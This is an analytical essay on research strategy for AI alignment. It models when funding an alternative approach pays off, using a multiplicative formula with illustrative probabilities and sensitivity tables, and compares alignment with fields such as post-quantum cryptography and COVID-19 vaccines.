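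AI progress can also shorten the trials. If AI systems double the speed of alignment research and halve the time until the deadline, the field can still run the same number of trials. But AI won't speed up every approach equally. A method that AI agents can test by running thousands of experiments might keep pace, while one that needs people to understand and agree on a new theory might not. The slower method would run out of time first, even if both had needed three years at the start.

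## Which features carry the most weight

An alternative that is not ready in time adds nothing, even if it works and everyone can see that it does. The other conditions for an alternative to pay are just as strict, so their probabilities multiply. The gain from moving some people to an alternative is

`gain = F × A × R × T − L`

where

- F is the chance that the leading approach fails after giving up some staff
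- A is the chance that the alternative works when the leading approach fails
- R is the chance that researchers recognise this
- T is the chance that they switch in time
- L is how far the leading approach's chance of success falls because fewer people work on it.

The calculations for the steel bridge and the space probe had this form. As a baseline, let F be 0.7, A be 0.3, and R and T each be 0.5. The alternative then rescues the field with probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0525. If L is 0.02, the gain is 0.0325, which raises the overall chance of success from 32 to about 35 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for alignment.

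The advice reverses when the product drops below 0.02, which is 38 per cent of 0.0525. Because the four probabilities are multiplied, this happens if any one of them falls below 38 per cent of its baseline value while the others stay the same. The gain also disappears if all four estimates are about 27 per cent too high.

The table changes one term at a time, over ranges that are also invented.

| Term | Baseline | No gain at | Gain at a low value | Gain at a high value |
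|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (leader fails) | 0.7 | 0.27 | +0.010 (at 0.4) | +0.051 (at 0.95) |
| A (alternative works) | 0.3 | 0.11 | −0.011 (at 0.05) | +0.068 (at 0.5) |
| R (recognition) | 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.010 (at 0.1) | +0.075 (at 0.9) |
| T (time to switch) | 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.015 (at 0.05) | +0.075 (at 0.9) |
| L (loss to leader) | 0.02 | 0.053 | +0.048 (at 0.005) | −0.028 (at 0.08) |

The four probabilities enter the formula in the same way, so their importance depends on how widely each one varies between fields. Over these ranges, F is the only term that never turns the gain into a loss. Arguments that the leading approach might fail therefore matter little unless someone thought it very likely to succeed. For someone who gives it an 80 per cent chance of working, the formula gives a small loss of 0.005.

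Three of the seven features mainly affect R: feedback, whether the object exists yet, and paradigm maturity. An adversarial target raises F and lowers A, because an opponent can defeat several methods at once. Deadlines and slow feedback lower T, and field size affects L.

Funding concentration mostly acts outside the formula, by changing the chance that anyone funds the alternative. If that chance is 30 per cent, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.0325, or about 0.01. A lack of funding can reduce the gain to zero but cannot make it negative.

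### Reliable feedback

Unreliable feedback does more damage than the formula shows, because the formula covers only cases where the leading approach fails. A poor test can also lead researchers to reject a leading approach that works. In the baseline, the leading approach works 30 per cent of the time. Suppose the alternative would fail in 70 per cent of those cases, and the tests wrongly indicate that the leading approach fails with probability w. Since researchers complete a switch half the time, the extra loss is 0.3 × w × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.105w. If w is 10 per cent, this loss removes about a third of the gain, and if w is 31 per cent, it removes all of it.

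A coin toss would catch half of all failures, which is the baseline value of R, but it would also reject half of the leading approaches that work. With these numbers the two effects cancel exactly, leaving the field 0.02 worse off for having split its staff. An estimate of R therefore means little without an estimate of the false alarm rate.

Researchers may not notice that their evidence is poor. In the published record that Danchev and colleagues used to study claims about drugs and genes, 60,159 findings (about 93 per cent) supported the claims and 4,253 opposed them, yet only 56 per cent of the claims replicated in automated experiments. Errors in those experiments could explain part of the gap, but someone who trusted the published agreement would have been much too confident.

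AI may make reliability the main constraint. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running alignment experiments, which suits AI agents well, from designing the measures those experiments use. He thinks designing the measures is often the hardest part, and that automating it is more like automating theoretical work. If so, AI could shorten trials and raise T well before it raises R.

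### Correlated failure

Of the four probabilities, A has the lowest baseline, so it has the most room to rise. If the alternative always worked when the leader failed, the gain would be 0.155, compared with 0.085 for perfect recognition or a guaranteed switch. A can also be zero, in which case better tests and more time would not help.

If two approaches have a probability s of being bound to succeed or fail together, and otherwise each has an independent 0.3 chance of working, A is 0.3 × (1 − s). The gain disappears when s exceeds 0.62, so a field can be better off without an alternative that looks promising.

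To estimate A, it helps to separate failure conditions that are specific to one family of techniques from general ones, as Dung and Mai do. Debate fails if people are at least as easy to persuade of falsehoods as of truths, but that would not affect a method that alters a model's internal representations. Dangerous generalisation from alignment training threatens both, so it can cause the alternative to fail in the same cases as the leader.

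Correlated failure matters most when approaches work together as layers. R and T then drop out of the formula, as they do for the probe's two coatings. With the baseline numbers, the gain is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.02, or 0.19, almost six times the earlier gain. However, this assumes either layer is enough by itself, which might not be true against a system that searches for gaps.

### Time to switch

People disagree about T more than about any other term, because their forecasts for highly capable AI range from 2027 to after 2050. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a reason for lower estimates. It warns that capabilities have advanced faster than several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. If a system can become dangerous before its release, researchers have less time than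 release dates suggest.

A field can switch methods quickly when the evidence is clear, as machine learning did after AlexNet's success. Researchers founded a conference for deep learning the following year (*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, 2025), and rival methods then faded rapidly (*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025).

That speed depended on reliable feedback. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Wilson says that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, researchers might have taken many more years to accept deep learning. R and T are therefore not fully independent, and better tests can raise both. The change was also faster because neural networks already existed when the old methods fell behind.

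Developers must also be willing to switch techniques. Dung and Mai use "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, which often includes some performance. They rate Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals, among the techniques with the fewest failure conditions. But they expect its safety tax to be high and doubt that companies afraid of falling behind would accept it.

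Suppose such a system would work in half the cases where the leading approach fails, but the chance that developers would adopt it in time is only 10 per cent. With R still at 0.5, the product is 0.0175, which is less than L. A close relative of the leading approach might work in only 10 per cent of those cases, but if the chance of adoption is 90 per cent, the product is 0.0315, which makes the less original alternative the better investment. Dung and Mai suggest publicly funded projects for expensive techniques, because such projects face less commercial pressure. If public funding raised the more original alternative's chance of adoption from 10 to 25 per cent, it would become the better investment.

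### The case for maturity, size or funding

A field's lack of maturity is an important cause of low R, because researchers who disagree about what success means won't agree that a test shows it. A reviewer who cares about useful chatbots, for example, might reject a good method for preventing AI takeover. Jha and colleagues recommend that authors say what they are trying to align and how they measure it, and that major conferences separate the subareas of alignment and choose reviewers for each. But R also depends on whether the tests are any good, and researchers can agree completely on a bad test, so maturity doesn't necessarily matter more than the tests.

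A field's size can matter more than all its other features when the leading approach is short of people. If splitting the staff reduces an approach's 32 per cent chance of success by a fifth, L is 0.064, and the alternative is not worth pursuing even with the other terms at their baseline values. A crowded approach such as iterative alignment probably loses very little from a split, so an alternative with a small chance of succeeding where it fails can be worthwhile.

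Alignment's funding is at more risk than the number of funders suggests if their money could disappear together. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a further $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI. He asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter passed on Claude's estimate of 10 per cent, but would have guessed higher.

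If the chance of a crash is 10 per cent in every two-year period, the chance of at least one in six years is 27 per cent. If a crash ended support for the alternative, the product would fall from 0.0525 to about 0.038, still more than L. One commenter on Chen's questions thought a crash would probably mean that rapid AI self-improvement was less imminent, in which case researchers would have less money but more time.

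### How the ranking depends on the assumptions

| Assumption | Feature that matters most |
|---|---|
| Developers can use the approaches together | Whether the target is adversarial, because an opponent can make layers fail together |
| The field must choose one approach and has plenty of time | Feedback, especially its reliability |
| The field must choose one approach within a few years | Deadline |
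| The leading approach is short of people | Field size |
| A good alternative exists but nobody will pay for it | Funding concentration |

Reliable feedback arguably matters most for research on systems more capable than today's. Poor feedback lowers R, adds false alarms and delays switching, and alignment researchers have no feedback from those systems. Correlated failure comes second, but it matters most for layered plans, such as the one Irving attributes to the large companies.

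Deadlines rank third. They are decisive for anyone confident that little time remains, but at the baseline a 20 per cent chance of switching in time is just enough to justify the alternative. Whether the object of study exists and how mature the field is rank next, because they matter mostly through their effect on feedback. Size and funding rank last for alignment as a whole, which has crowded approaches and growing budgets, but either could rank first for a small approach that needs expensive experiments.

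### Five fields compared with alignment

The next table scores five fields on how closely they match research on aligning future systems, with 2 for a close match, 1 for partial and 0 for poor. The machine learning scores cover the period from the first contests in 1987 to the mid-2010s.

| Feature | Alignment in late 2026 | Machine learning | Post-quantum cryptography | Quantum error correction | COVID-19 vaccines | Drug–gene biology |
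|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Fast on proxies, none on future systems | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Adversarial target | Possibly an intelligent opponent | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Object exists yet | Only weaker versions | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Maturity | No agreed test of success | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Size | Hundreds of specialists | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Funding concentration | A few large funders | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
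| Deadline | Uncertain, possibly near | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 14 | | 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

These scores are judgements, and another analyst would change some of them. Cryptography gets 1 for feedback because researchers can easily confirm that an attack works but cannot confirm that an algorithm is safe. Drug–gene biology gets 2 because repeated confirmation was a very poor guide to the truth. The scores for size and funding are the roughest, but cryptography would still come first if it scored 0 on both.

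Alignment researchers can learn from post-quantum cryptography because an alternative based on different mathematics survived weaknesses that nobody had predicted. They can't learn from it how to recognise success in a field without agreed definitions. A published algorithm also doesn't change while people attack it, whereas an AI system might.

Quantum error correction shows that researchers can develop ideas decades before there is a machine to test them on. It offers no evidence about deadlines or opponents, and its researchers knew from a theorem what to measure.

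The vaccine programme is evidence about testing existing candidates in parallel when every month matters. Most of that lesson depends on the programme's large, trustworthy trials.

Machine learning shows how shared tests help researchers change their minds, but not what to do when the tests measure the wrong thing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* does describe a warning from the field's later history, when scientists came to use benchmarks to justify claims that the benchmarks were not designed to support.

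Drug–gene biology differs from the other fields because the study compared independent teams and methods, not competing approaches to one problem. The study can help alignment researchers decide who should check a result, and so raise R, but it doesn't estimate the gain from an additional approach.

The order also depends on the weights:

| Weights | Order of the fields, with scores |
|---|---|
| All features equal | Cryptography 9; quantum error correction and drug–gene biology 5; machine learning and vaccines 4 |
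| Feedback counts six times | Drug–gene biology 15; cryptography 14; quantum error correction 10; machine learning and vaccines 4 |
| Deadline counts four times | Cryptography 15; vaccines 7; quantum error correction and drug–gene biology 5; machine learning 4 |
| Only maturity, size and funding count | Machine learning 4; drug–gene biology 3; the other three 2 |

The scores also depend on which part of alignment the analyst is considering. For faults in present models, the object of study already exists, researchers can test it quickly, and they mostly agree on methods. Machine learning would then score about 10 on the same scale, and post-quantum cryptography about 6.

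### Why equal weights are not equally important

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied indices that add up weighted scores, such as university league tables. They found that a variable's weight is often a poor guide to its influence on the result. In their example, a dean puts publications, teaching and administration on the same scale and weights them equally. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is correlated with publications, teaching and administration each have almost three times as much influence as publications.

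In this example, a variable's influence is measured by its squared correlation with the total. In the table of five fields, that figure is 0.61 for an adversarial target and 0.12 for feedback, although both have the same weight. An analyst who believes feedback matters most but still adds up the columns gets a ranking driven mainly by other features.

Adding up scores also lets a close match on one feature offset a poor match on another. Paruolo and colleagues note that critics have objected to such indices for this reason. The objection is especially strong here because the four conditions multiply. Equally concentrated funding does not make two fields more comparable on recognition if one has excellent tests and the other has none. The total can help an analyst decide which field to study first, but evidence about each condition should come from the field that matches alignment on that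 condition.

### Objections to matching

Five fields are far too few to estimate the effects of seven features. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes reports that researchers may need 15 to 20 cases per variable before weights fitted to the data predict better than equal weights. For seven features, that would be 105 to 140 fields.

Dawes argues that simple scores can be useful without fitted weights, because experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In one example, a university admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with professors' later ratings of the students. An equally weighted score based on exam scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college correlated 0.48. Only 23 of the 111 students had usable committee ratings, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

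His method works best when each variable pushes the outcome in one direction, whatever the values of the others. Deadlines don't meet this condition. In the earlier example with three approaches, splitting the staff was the better plan only when the deadline was between 5.2 and 9 years away. A simple score is therefore safer for choosing fields to study than for predicting how much diversity would help.

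Analysts can also reduce the number of features by grouping them under the four conditions, or compare one field before and after a single feature changed. AI research before and after its first contests is close to such a case, although computers improved at the same time as the field's tests.

Each of the five fields has the same score for an adversarial target as for deadlines, so comparing these fields cannot show which of the two features caused a difference in what diversity achieved. To separate them, an analyst would need a field with intelligent opponents but no expected deadline, such as conventional cryptography, or one with a deadline but a passive target, such as a space mission with a fixed launch window.

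The most damaging objection is that analysts can choose features that suit their conclusion. Two features from the table are enough to put any of the five fields at the top:

- Maturity and funding favour machine learning.
- Adversarial target and deadline favour post-quantum cryptography.
- Existence and maturity favour quantum error correction.
- Feedback and funding favour drug–gene biology.
- Adversarial target and funding put vaccines level with cryptography.

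An analyst who already knows what diversity did in each field can therefore get almost any lesson and call the process systematic. The choice of cases matters in other research too. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) simulated comparative case studies and found that rules for selecting cases differ greatly in how reliably they produce correct causal conclusions.

The remedy is to set the features, weights and scoring rules before reading what diversity did in any of the fields. Ideally, one person would score the fields and another, who had not seen the scores, would record the lessons. This goes further than the structured method that Green and Armstrong tested. The scores in the table above don't meet this standard, because they cover fields whose lessons were already known.

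Analysts should also report disagreement between fields instead of only averaging the results. Suppose one comparison field suggests that R is 0.2 and another suggests 0.8. With the other terms at their baseline values, the gain from diversity is 0.001 in the first case and 0.064 in the second. The average, 0.0325, would seem to justify diversifying even if the first field is the better match and the gain is close to zero. Someone deciding how to spend money needs to know that the gain depends on R, and might do best to fund research on better tests.

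Finally, some people say that alignment is unique, so no other field can inform it. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues tested similar claims about IT projects in *The Uniqueness Trap*. They asked the managers of 219 projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Managers gave 59 projects a score of seven or more. The researchers then searched a database of 6,219 other projects and found a similar earlier project in the same organisation or industry for every one of the 59. One manager had given a standard software package the highest score because it was new to the Czech Republic, although the company had already installed it in nearly 1,000 places.

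Projects that their managers rated as more unusual went further over budget, by an average of five percentage points for each point on the rating scale. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that managers who think they have nothing to learn from others make worse decisions.

This evidence shows that people overestimate how unusual their work is, but some projects may still be unprecedented. A bank's software project is much more likely to have a close precedent than an attempt to control a system more capable than its makers. For projects with no direct precedent, Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend breaking the project into parts and finding a comparison for each. This advice is more relevant to alignment, and it is also the reason to match a different field to each condition.

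They also describe how, in 2004, a Swedish official needed to estimate the cost of decommissioning nuclear plants when no country had carried out such a programme. He proposed using the cost risks of roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a floor, assuming the nuclear risks would be higher. The government could start collecting money on that basis and adjust the amount as it learned more.

A comparator can set a limit for alignment in the same way. Drug developers can eventually test a treatment on patients, whereas alignment researchers can't yet test anything on the systems they worry about most, so recognition in drug development is probably a ceiling for R in alignment. If that ceiling were 0.15, the alternative would not be worth pursuing at the other baseline values, whatever the exact figure for alignment. A ceiling of 0.4 would leave the question open, because the true value could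 be on either side of 0.19.
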